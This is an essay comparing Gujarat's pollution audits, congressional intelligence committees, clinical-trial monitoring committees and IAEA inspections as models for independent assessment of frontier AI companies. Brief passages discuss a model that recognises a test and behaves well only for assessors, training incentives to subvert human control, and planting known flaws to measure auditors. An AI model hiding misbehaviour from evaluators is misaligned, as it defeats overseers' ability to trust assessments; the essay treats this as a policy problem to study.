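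Pollution regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's model but did not adopt it. In August 2025 the national government issued Environment Audit Rules that require auditors to be assigned at random across India. The rules also ban auditors from projects in which they have a financial or family interest, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students, points out that the rules do not require anyone to publish the audits. The public must therefore rely on officials to notice a bad audit and act on it.

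### Applying the remedies to AI

Random assignment needs enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 certified audit firms in the study's first year, and more volunteered for the reformed system than it could use. Far fewer organizations can assess a frontier AI model, and they specialize in different things. A random draw might send a team that studies the insides of models to examine how a company monitors its staff. Assignments would also have to be long enough for auditors to learn about the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest more than a year where an auditor must first get to know a complicated client, as in financial audit.

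Central payment would probably change less in AI than it did in Gujarat. METR and Transluce take no fee but still depend on the companies for access, and a company can refuse them access next time no matter who pays. To copy what worked in Gujarat, an outside body would have to decide which auditors get access as well as which get paid.

Backchecks are the hardest part of the experiment to copy. A second team with the same equipment can measure a factory's particulate matter again ten days later, and some AI findings can be rechecked in the same way. For example, a second team could rerun the benchmarks behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress if Anthropic gave it the same models. The team would be repeating the measurement, as Gujarat's colleges did when they went back to the factory. That would be a stronger check than the PCAOB's inspections of financial auditors, which review the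 auditor's file.

Apollo's task at OpenAI is different because it includes judging whether training gave models an incentive to subvert human control, which no instrument measures directly. A second team could repeat Apollo's tests, and a different result would be a useful warning. The same result would be weaker evidence, because both teams' methods might miss the same problem. A model that recognizes a test could also behave well for both teams, much as a factory can switch on its filters for a scheduled visit. A bonus for accuracy would be risky here because, without an independent measure of the truth, it would pay assessors to agree with one another.

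Duflo and colleagues mention another check, from a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. In AI, a regulator could have a company train a known flaw into some copies of a model and mix them with the ordinary copies it gives to assessors. An assessor who found eight of ten planted flaws would have a measured *d* of 0.8 for flaws of that kind. That figure might be too high for flaws that arise by accident in training, since nobody knows how closely the planted ones resemble them.

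## Legislative committees that oversee intelligence agencies

Unlike Gujarat's factories before the reform, American intelligence agencies have never chosen their own auditors. They are overseen by members of Congress, whom voters elect and party leaders assign to the Senate and House intelligence committees. The committees study secret programs and tell the public whether the programs are lawful and useful, usually without giving the evidence.

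The Senate and House intelligence committees grew out of a December 1974 New York Times report that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2011) reproduces a speech in which Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate committee, recounted the history. CIA officials had decided that the 1947 law barring the agency from internal security work contained "gray areas", and on that reading they opened mail, tapped phones and kept files on more than 10,000 citizens. Senator Frank Church led an investigation that lasted nearly two years and produced fourteen reports. The Senate set up its permanent committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

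### Who sees the secrets

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, because their office entitles them to see secrets, but their staff do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a senator can normally have two cleared aides outside the committees, and a House member's personal aides cannot get access to the most sensitive category of intelligence. House members who are not on the intelligence committee can ask to read its files, but the committee may refuse or offer only a briefing. Most of the 535 members therefore rely largely on the committees' assurances when they vote on secret programs.

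Sometimes the full committees are not told about an activity. The president can limit notice of a covert operation to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. By custom, agencies tell only the four committee leaders about some other sensitive activities.

Such briefings can leave a legislator unable to judge what he has heard. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, was briefed on warrantless wiretapping by the National Security Agency (NSA). He could not consult his staff or a lawyer. That day he sent the vice president a handwritten letter saying he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program, and he kept a copy. When the New York Times revealed the wiretapping in 2005, President Bush could truthfully reply that he had briefed leaders of Congress, although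 Wyden, who had been on the committee throughout, had heard nothing about it.

The law requires agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", but members cannot easily enforce this when they don't know what is missing. Agencies can also withhold information. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the office of the director of national intelligence briefly stopped sending reports to lawmakers after the American attack on Iran in June 2025, and again after US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. The director's team had accused lawmakers of leaking to the press.

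### Publishing over a president's objection

The Senate committee has one power that no AI assessor has. Section 8 of the resolution that created it lets the Senate publish classified information even if the president objects. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) sets out the steps:

1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
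2. It consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders, then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the nation outweighs the public interest. If he does not object, the committee may publish.
4. If he does object, the committee or the two Senate leaders together may refer the dispute to the full Senate. They do not have to.
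5. The Senate debates the matter in closed session and votes in the open by the ninth day after the referral, without revealing the secret. It can approve the disclosure, reject it or leave the decision to the committee.

The Senate has apparently never completed this procedure. According to Point of Order, the full chamber had never voted under Section 8 as of August 2014, and no such vote has come to light since. The best precedent, which predates the rule, is the Church committee's revelation in November 1975 that the NSA had been reading Americans' telegrams for decades. The committee made this public even though the Ford administration had called disclosure dangerous.

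In 2003 Senator Bob Graham asked the committee to release a withheld part of a congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks. The committee's leaders refused without holding a vote, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2013). Some experts told the newspaper that Section 8 was still useful as a bargaining chip, which is plausible only if members know about it. Wyden and a Republican colleague, Tom Coburn, both admitted they had not known the provision existed.

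The House has a similar rule. Its intelligence committee invoked the rule in January 2018 to release a Republican memo criticizing the FBI. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that nobody had used the rule successfully before. President Trump agreed to the release, so the House did not have to overrule him. When the committee voted to release the Democrats' reply, Trump objected, and the Democrats negotiated a redacted version.

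### The phone records program

From 2006 the NSA used Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law, to collect records of most phone calls in the United States. The records included the phone numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. An analyst could start with a number with a suspected link to terrorism and follow its contacts for three steps. If each phone had 40 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach more than 65,000 phones.

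Section 215 allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued in secret that everyone's records were relevant, because it needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only from the government, accepted this argument and renewed the program more than 30 times. The court also depended on what the NSA told it. In 2009 the court learned that the agency had been checking new call records against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard the court had set.

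Members of the intelligence committees knew about the program. Before votes to renew the law, the Justice Department wrote classified summaries for the rest of Congress. In 2011 senators could read the summary in a secure room, but the House committee offered other representatives briefings instead of sharing it with them.

Wyden opposed the renewal, telling the Senate on May 26, 2011, that when Americans learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry." He and Mark Udall, a Democrat from Colorado, proposed making the government publish its interpretation without describing any particular program. Their amendment did not get a vote, and Congress renewed the law for four years. Wyden later explained that Senate rules had barred him from giving specifics.

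At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question a day earlier. Wyden and other members who knew about the program could tell the answer was false, but they could not correct it in public. Wyden's staff asked Clapper's office to correct it, and the office declined.

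Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a copy of one of the court's orders, and The Guardian published it on June 5. The order required a Verizon company to hand over all its customers' call records every day. Clapper apologized to the committee that month for an answer he called "clearly erroneous", and said he had been thinking of a different program. Prosecutors never charged Clapper.

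Leaders of both committees defended the phone program. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House committee, said this program and another had stopped terrorist attacks 54 times. In October the NSA's director conceded that the phone records had mattered in only one or two of those cases.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, then examined the classified evidence. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no terrorist threat in which the phone records made a "concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014). beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report* quotes the board's conclusion that the program "lacks a viable legal foundation". The ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program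 is illegal and ineffective* reported that the board split three to two.

A federal appeals court ruled unanimously in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorized the program, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year. In 2020 another appeals court also found the program unlawful and said officials had exaggerated its role in the prosecution they cited most often.

The board had seen classified evidence, as the committees had, but reached a very different verdict, probably in part because its members had no past decisions to defend. Leaders of the intelligence committees had known about the program for years and had supported renewing the law. But the board was easier to disable than a committee of Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to issue official reports.

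### What the warnings alone could tell the public

A careful reader in 2011 could infer a good deal from what Wyden and Udall said. They had revealed that the law had a secret interpretation, which differed greatly from what the public thought it allowed. Udall had also complained about "unfettered" access to bulk data such as a cellphone company's records. Infowarrior's *There’s a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says*, a reposted 2011 Wired article, quotes an outside observer who correctly concluded that the government was collecting something in bulk, perhaps through a "communication-records dragnet".

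But it was still a guess, and the Justice Department had suggested otherwise. In testimony that March, its top national security official had described much more individual requests, such as those for hotel and car rental records.

Suppose a reader in 2011 thought there was a 10% chance that the government was collecting nearly everyone's phone records. Suppose also that Wyden had an 80% chance of giving such a warning if it was, and a 20% chance of giving the same warning about some milder secret if it wasn't. After the warning, the reader should put the chance of mass collection at about 31%, which is much more worrying but still unlikely. If Clapper would always deny a program that did not exist and would deny a real one half the time, his denial lowers the chance to 18%, so a false official answer can undo much of the effect of a true warning that nobody is free to explain.

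The public also could do little on suspicion alone. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a different surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. After Snowden's leak, the American Civil Liberties Union could sue over the phone records because it was a customer of the Verizon company named in the order. METR described the kind of evidence Anthropic had removed in its redaction summary, but Wyden could not have given that much detail without breaking Senate rules.

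Wyden's later warnings deserve more weight because this one proved correct. In March 2026 he told the Senate that a secret interpretation of Section 702 also affected Americans' privacy. Section 702 lets the government collect foreigners' communications, including many with Americans, without a warrant. Outsiders cannot check a warning whose subject is still secret, so Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* goes too far when it argues that he has been right every time. His record is good evidence that he does not invent problems, but it does not show how serious the next one is.

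The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say on the floor, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. But the Senate can still punish its members, for example by removing them from a committee or expelling them. A senator can therefore lose access to secrets for revealing a real abuse, but may never face any penalty for wrongly defending a secret program.

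### The Senate study of CIA detention

The Senate committee published far more about the CIA's secret prisons. From 2002 the agency held suspected terrorists abroad and used waterboarding and other brutal methods on some of them. The CIA did not brief the full committee on these methods until September 2006, hours before President Bush publicly acknowledged the prisons.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Study on the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) grew out of an inquiry into the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. Committee staff reviewed about 6.3 million pages of documents at a cost of $40 million, according to KEYT, a California television station. In December 2012, the committee approved the full study of more than 6,700 pages. Two years later, after months of argument with the White House and the CIA about redactions, it released a 525-page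 summary. The committee had asked the president to declassify the summary rather than use Section 8.

The staff compared what the CIA had told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress with the agency's own records from the time. They checked 20 prominent cases in which the CIA credited harsh interrogation with a success, and concluded that all 20 accounts were wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases, the CIA already had the information from another source, or the prisoner had given it before the harsh treatment began. The summary quotes and cites the records, so readers can follow the reasoning even though they cannot read most of the files.

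The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read the documents at a building it had leased, on computers it had set up, with a section of the network reserved for the committee. In 2010 about 900 documents that the staff had received disappeared from the system. The staff also found an internal CIA review that, according to Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, agreed with some of their findings. CIA employees then searched the committee's side of the network to learn how the staff had obtained the review.

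In March 2014, Feinstein said the CIA might have broken the law and violated the separation of powers by searching the committee's files. Its director, John Brennan, denied that the agency had hacked into Senate computers. In July, the agency's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. A review board he appointed later recommended no punishment. An accountant would have strong grounds to resign if a client searched the audit team's files. The committee could not resign, but Feinstein was able to describe the search on the Senate floor.

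The CIA and six of the committee's seven Republicans published rebuttals alongside the summary. The CIA admitted serious mistakes in running the program and some inaccurate statements about its results. It maintained that interrogations of prisoners who had undergone harsh methods had produced useful intelligence, but said nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained it. The Republicans wrote, "We have no doubt that the CIA's detention program saved lives". They complained that the staff had not interviewed the officers involved. The committee's majority said it had not done the interviews because of a criminal investigation then under way, and relied on the CIA's earlier interviews instead.

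The complaint about the lack of interviews is fair, because documents can omit what everyone in the room knew. It matters less for the finding that the CIA gave inaccurate accounts, because that finding rests on comparing the agency's statements with its own records, and the agency conceded part of it. Readers can be most confident where the opposing accounts agree. They have less reason to be confident about what gentler questioning would have achieved, because archival records cannot establish it.

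The full study is still classified. In 2015 the committee's new Republican chairman, Richard Burr, asked the Obama administration to return its copies. When a journalist sued to obtain the study in 2021, the Democratic-controlled Senate voted to have its lawyers defend the committee, according to the Congressional Record (2021).

### What Britain's committee missed

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee reported twice on rendition, the transfer of prisoners between countries without normal legal process. Its members come from both houses of Parliament. The committee sends its reports to the prime minister, who can require redactions. It marks each redaction with asterisks in the published text.

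| | 2007 report | 2018 report |
|---|---|---|
| Power to get evidence | Could request information, which agency heads could withhold in some cases | Could require information, unless a minister vetoed it |
| Evidence | Mainly testimony and material supplied by the agencies | About 40,000 original documents and 50 hours of testimony |
| Main finding | No evidence of British complicity in renditions that risked torture | Britain paid or offered to pay for renditions in 3 cases, and suggested, planned or agreed to them in 28 |

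The first report used a narrower definition of the worst kind of rendition, and the second covered events up to 2010. But the definition does not explain the whole difference between the two reports. In March 2004 the CIA flew Abdel Hakim Belhaj, an opponent of Libya's dictator Muammar Gaddafi, to Tripoli with his pregnant wife. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had told the Libyans where to find him. A senior MI6 officer then wrote to Gaddafi's intelligence chief to congratulate him on the arrival of the "air cargo". The 2007 report did not mention the case. The letter came to light in 2011 because rebels captured Tripoli and a human rights group found it in an abandoned office.

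The 2007 committee may well have been honest and careful with the material it had. But when an assessor reads only what the agency selects, "no evidence" can mean that the agency did not hand any over. The 2018 report also had gaps. The government would not let the committee question officers who had been involved at the time, so the committee ended its inquiry early in protest and published what it had found.

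### Whether politicians are harder to capture

Defenders of legislative oversight argue that a politician is harder to capture than a hired auditor. An accounting firm that offends its client can lose the fee, and an AI assessor can lose its access, but a senator who offends the CIA keeps the seat and salary and helps set the agency's budget. On the Senate committee, the majority party has only one more seat than the minority, which supplies the vice chair. A rival party has a reason to look for faults, whereas auditor independence rules only try to remove a firm's reasons to please its client.

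The CIA study supports this argument. Democrats investigated a program that a Republican president had started, and they kept going when a Democratic administration wanted more redactions. The phone records case counts against it. Presidents of both parties had run the program and leaders of both parties had approved of it, so neither side had much to gain by exposing it. The two members who gave the strongest warnings, Wyden and Udall, belonged to the president's own party.

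The committees' control of money also has limits, because it works only on spending they know about. In the 1980s Congress banned government support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but White House officials secretly funded them with profits from selling weapons to Iran.

A dispute in 2026 tested several of these powers. On March 17 the surveillance court issued a secret opinion that, according to Wyden (2026), describes serious abuses of Section 702. In April Wyden refused to let the Senate quickly extend the law until the committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, and its senior Democrat, Mark Warner, agreed to ask for the opinion's release within 15 days. *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that Cotton accused him of distorting secrets and warned of "consequences". Wyden got the joint letter, but the administration refused the request.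 It then missed a legal deadline in September for declassifying the opinion, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026).

Wyden wrote a classified letter about the opinion and left the letter in a secure room for other senators, so they could vote with more information than the public had. On November 24, EPIC, a privacy group, sued to obtain the opinion. EPIC describes it as the only legal document allowing the surveillance program to continue while Congress considers restoring the law.

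*After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They will take over the committees in January 2027, and the Senate committee could then vote by simple majority to start the Section 8 procedure for the opinion.

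## Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

In a clinical trial, a data monitoring committee of outside experts studies secret evidence and gives a verdict with little explanation. The secrecy normally ends with the trial, when researchers publish the results and readers can judge whether the experts were right. By contrast, the Senate committee's full study of CIA detention remains secret.

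The experts form a data monitoring committee, which many trials call a data and safety monitoring board. A typical trial randomly assigns patients to a new drug or to a placebo or older drug. The trial is blinded if neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which treatment. While the trial is running, the committee reviews unblinded results comparing the groups and advises the sponsor, usually the drug's maker, whether to continue. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides, describes a typical committee as three to nine outsiders, mostly doctors with one or two statisticians, who meet once or twice a year.

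### Why only the committee sees the results

Somebody has to check a trial's results before it ends, so that a drug that is killing patients can be stopped early. But the people running the trial can spoil it if they see those results. Suppose 45 patients on the placebo have died so far and 30 on the new drug. A doctor who knew this might keep very sick patients out of the trial to spare them the risk of getting the placebo. Patients might leave and demand the drug. The company might redefine success to fit the numbers. The drug's early lead could be luck, and such changes would make it hard to find out.

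The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore advises that only the committee and the statisticians who serve it should see comparisons between the groups, even if the groups are labeled only A and B (*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, 2024). The agency notes that this also helps the sponsor. If another trial reveals a danger, a sponsor that has not seen its own results can change its trial without anyone suspecting that those results prompted the change.

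While a trial runs, its sponsor is supposed to know as little about the results as the public does. A sponsor that hasn't seen the interim results cannot pick out the bad ones to hide. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, can see the evidence they ask assessors to leave out.

The 2024 document was still a draft in July 2026, according to the FDA, so the 2006 guidance it would replace remained current. Both documents are advisory, and US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enroll patients without their consent. The FDA still strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious harm. In November 2026 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, proposed extending its monitoring policy from trials to all the clinical research it supports, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*.

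### How repeated looks mislead

Suppose a drug does nothing. A researcher who tests for an effect once, at the usual 5% level, has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If the researcher tests five times at equal intervals during the trial and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten tests it is 19%.

Early results are also unstable. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment that had no effect. When each group had 143 patients, 29 had recovered in one and 45 in the other, a difference that was significant at the 5% level. By the end of the trial the groups were much larger but the gap was still 16 patients, so the difference was no longer significant.

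In 1979 the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming proposed solving this by requiring much stronger evidence at the early looks. The table gives their limits for five evenly spaced looks. The z-score measures how large the difference is compared with what chance usually produces. The last column is a worked example for a trial with two equal groups that continues until 200 patients have died.

| Look | Limit (z-score) | Odds of so large a difference if the drug does nothing | Smallest split of deaths that passes the limit |
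|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 | 35 to 5 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 1 in 800 | 55 to 25 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 1 in 120 | 75 to 45 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 1 in 44 | 95 to 65 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 1 in 24 | 115 to 85 |

In this example, the limit is a lead of 30 deaths at every look, which is an overwhelming difference after 40 deaths but a modest one after 200. Without the correction, a split of 27 to 13 would stop the trial at the first look. The five tests together have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the final limit is only slightly above the 1.96 required for a single test, so the sponsor gives up little by allowing the early looks.

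A committee can still act quickly when a treatment works very well. The Washington slides describe a trial of whether the drug AZT could stop pregnant women with HIV from infecting their babies. After 363 births, a little over half the planned number, 13 babies in the AZT group and 40 in the placebo group had HIV. The z-score was 4.03, far past any O'Brien–Fleming limit for that stage, and in 1994 the committee recommended ending enrollment.

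Committees usually require less evidence of harm than of benefit to stop a trial. Stopping limits are guides, and Ciolino and colleagues argue that a committee should weigh them alongside everything else it knows about the trial. Outsiders therefore have to trust the committee's judgment as well as its calculations.

### The charter and the meetings

The committee works under a written charter, which the FDA wants every member to accept before the first interim analysis and preferably before the first patient enrolls. The charter sets out the questions the committee will answer, the data it will see, its schedule, who may attend its meetings, the recommendations it can make, and the rules for stopping the trial early. The committee should not redesign the trial once it has seen unblinded results.

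Setting the test in advance would also help AI assessors. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress varied widely depending on its assumptions. If METR had published those assumptions before seeing the data, readers would have had less need to trust its choice.

Committee meetings often have an open session, which the sponsor and the trial's doctors can attend. They discuss recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork, and the sponsor can pass on news from other trials. In the closed session, the committee discusses the comparison between the trial's groups with only the statistician who prepared it. The FDA thinks this statistician should ideally be independent of the sponsor, but should also know the trial well enough to notice when something looks wrong.

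The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. If it wants no changes, its report can be as short as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." If it wants changes, the FDA advises the committee to release only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor makes the final decision but almost always accepts the committee's recommendation, according to the University of Washington.

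The sponsor normally appoints the committee and pays its members, just as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. The FDA advises that members should have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and that people with strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable. It also warns that too rigid a definition of independence would exclude the researchers who know most, a problem AI companies and their assessors share.

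The committee has two safeguards that Gujarat's auditors lacked. A blinded sponsor can't easily tell whether the committee is being lenient, so it has less opportunity to reward leniency. After the trial, the FDA can ask for the committee's minutes and the data behind each interim analysis.

### What "continue as planned" tells an outsider

An outsider can infer from a recommendation to continue that the committee has not seen enough to justify stopping the trial. The drug may be working well but not yet past the limit for stopping early. It may also be useless, or even harmful if the committee considers the harm uncertain or outweighed by the benefits.

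Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a drug works, and the trial is large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit by the end. With the five limits above, even a drug that works has only about a 13% chance of crossing the line by the second look. A useless drug has almost none. So "continue" is the expected answer in both cases, and hearing it after the second look lowers the outsider's estimate only from 50% to about 47%. (Many trials also stop if success has become very unlikely, and then "continue" is slightly encouraging.)

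Investors often read extra meaning into a committee's decision to let a trial continue. In March 2013 a committee let Merck go on with IMPROVE-IT, a large trial of its cholesterol drug Vytorin. Citeline's *IMPROVE-IT Go-Ahead Gives Merck Temporary Reprieve On Vytorin* reported that the decision reassured investors that significant safety problems were unlikely. That was a reasonable inference about a large and obvious danger, which would probably have led the committee to stop the trial, but the decision was much weaker evidence about a moderate one. The final results, announced in 2014, showed a small benefit and no serious new safety problem.

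### AstraZeneca's outdated figure

Committees rarely contradict a sponsor in public, but one came close in March 2021. On March 22, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had shown 79% efficacy against symptomatic disease in a trial conducted mostly in the United States. BioSpace's *U.S. Officials* reports that the figure came from 141 cases among 32,449 participants.

The committee had seen newer results and complained to the company and two government bodies, including the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which had helped organize the trial and set up the committee. Soon after midnight, NIAID published the complaint in a statement that WITF (2021) called unusual. NIAID warned that outdated information "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data" (Gale, 2021). The committee's letter then reached the press. The committee read the available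 data as showing efficacy between 69% and 74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021).

AstraZeneca replied that the 79% came from an interim analysis planned in advance, with a cut-off date of February 17. In the statement quoted in HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021), the company added that it had already looked at a preliminary version of the main analysis and found the results consistent. CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reported that the company agreed to give the committee its latest data. On March 25, AstraZeneca announced a revised figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. The paper published that September reported 74% efficacy.

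The company was right that 79% and 76% are statistically compatible, since the margin of error around the later figure ran from 68% to 82%. But the newer cases suggested lower efficacy. The two announcements imply that about 20 of the 49 additional cases were in the vaccine group and 29 in the placebo group. Because the trial gave the vaccine to two people for each one who got the placebo, those cases alone would imply an efficacy of only about 65%. That is a rough figure from few cases, but it shows why the committee objected. Fixing a cut-off date in advance prevents a company from choosing the most favorable day to stop counting, but it doesn't justify announcing the older result when the company already has a less favorable one.

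The correction took three days and probably damaged trust in AstraZeneca more than announcing 76% at the start would have. The correction depended on NIAID, which could speak publicly. A committee that answers only to a company may have no one outside the company to write to.

### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. In 1999 the company began VIGOR, a trial comparing it with the older painkiller naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx roughly halved serious gut damage, but that more patients had heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen.

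The trial's committee noticed the problem early. On November 18, 1999, it discussed "excess deaths and cardiovascular adverse experiences" in the Vioxx group, according to *Most Recent Vioxx Study Shows Merck Will Need More Than Courtroom Theatrics* (2005), a post on the partisan blog Vioxx Plaintiffs News Center. By that meeting, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen, NPR reported in 2006. If the two drugs were equally risky, a split this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. The committee let the trial continue. When it met again a month later, the gap was still about twofold, and it again let the trial continue but asked Merck to plan a proper analysis of the heart results.

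The committee had serious reasons to hesitate about stopping the trial. VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so the difference in heart attacks could have arisen because Vioxx caused them or because naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. Vioxx was also protecting patients from bleeding ulcers, which can kill. And stopping early would have left less evidence about whether Vioxx caused heart attacks.

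The naproxen theory mattered a great deal to doctors deciding whether Vioxx was dangerous in itself, but less to the patients in the trial, because under either explanation those on Vioxx were having more heart trouble than they would have had on naproxen. Whether the gut benefit made up for this was a close call even in the final results. The Vioxx group had 21 fewer of the most serious gut complications (16 against 37), but 26 more heart attacks, strokes and other serious clotting events by the FDA reviewers' count (45 against 19). The committee could reasonably have continued the trial, but it could also have asked for the patients to be warned.

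Its chair had a conflict of interest in making that decision. Court cases later revealed that his family held about $70,000 of Merck shares. Around the time the trial ended, he also signed a contract to consult for the company at $5,000 a day. An accountant with such shares could not have audited Merck's books. A statistician employed by Merck presented the unblinded results to the committee, an arrangement that the FDA's draft discourages. None of this proves that money influenced the vote, and the other members had voted the same way. But such ties matter even when they have no effect, because someone who has to trust a committee's unexplained verdict cannot tell a careful decision from a biased one.

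Merck published the trial in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, reporting 17 heart attacks on Vioxx but omitting three more. The company said the paper was accurate because those three had happened after a predetermined cut-off date, according to a news report reposted by Beasley Allen, a law firm that represented Vioxx patients. But Merck had chosen that date shortly before the trial ended, and it kept counting gut problems, where Vioxx looked better, for another month. The journal's editors objected that this skewed the results. A charter that fixed both cut-off dates before the first patient enrolled would have prevented the dispute.

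The FDA had the fuller data, which showed heart attacks in 0.5% of Vioxx patients and 0.1% of naproxen patients, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. Vioxx still carried no warning about this risk until April 2002. Berman (2021) argues from internal emails that Merck knew of the increased risk while it promoted the drug, and that a panel of FDA advisers avoided its responsibility when it met in February 2001.

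Another Merck trial, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo, so a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference. In September 2004 the trial's committee recommended stopping the drug because of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew Vioxx within days. More than 80 million people had taken it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* reports 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in APPROVe, and suggests that this could mean 1.3 million worldwide. The worldwide figure is probably far too high, because it applies the risk of patients who took Vioxx for up to three years to every user.

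### When the secrecy ends

The final results can expose a committee's mistakes. Readers of a completed trial can see how many patients died in each group and ask whether the committee should have acted sooner. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial reports, also tells researchers to explain their interim analyses and stopping rules. Committee members therefore know that outsiders may later examine a decision to continue the trial.

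A decision to stop is harder to test, because the rest of the trial never happens. Sometimes patients not included in the interim results provide a little extra evidence. A Brazilian trial of a stroke treatment stopped after the results from 174 of 690 planned patients looked very good. By then 221 had enrolled, and the estimated benefit barely changed when researchers included all of them.

None of this works if the sponsor doesn't publish the results. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of a drug for irregular heartbeats in which nine patients on the drug died, compared with one on the placebo. Nobody published the trial at the time, and similar drugs went on to kill many thousands of Americans. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors of many trials to post their results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found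 that only 41% of the trials they checked had met the deadline, and about 64% had posted results at all.

AI companies could borrow the idea of temporary secrecy, since training methods valuable to a rival today may be common knowledge in two years. Anthropic could agree now to release, on a fixed date, the text it removed from METR's November report, and could seal a copy so that nobody could alter it before then. Readers would still have to take METR's word during the years when it mattered most. But METR would know that readers would eventually see the evidence, and Anthropic would have to consider how each redaction would look once it was public.

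## Nuclear safeguards inspections by the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world. Each year it reports publicly whether countries have kept their nuclear material out of weapons, but it publishes almost none of the measurements behind that conclusion. Most of its evidence stays secret indefinitely, unlike clinical trials, which normally stay secret for a few years.

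The agency's authority comes mainly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. All members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and must sign a safeguards agreement that lets the IAEA check. The plants that make or recycle reactor fuel can also supply the enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, so knowing that a plant has a peaceful purpose isn't enough.

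### How the agency checks a country

A country declares its nuclear facilities and all its nuclear material, then reports every change. Inspectors check these accounts by counting fuel rods, weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples for laboratories to analyze.

Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and seals. Once inspectors have measured the plutonium in a container, they can close it with a seal that nobody can remove without leaving a trace. At the next visit, they only need to check the seal. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". In 2025, it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

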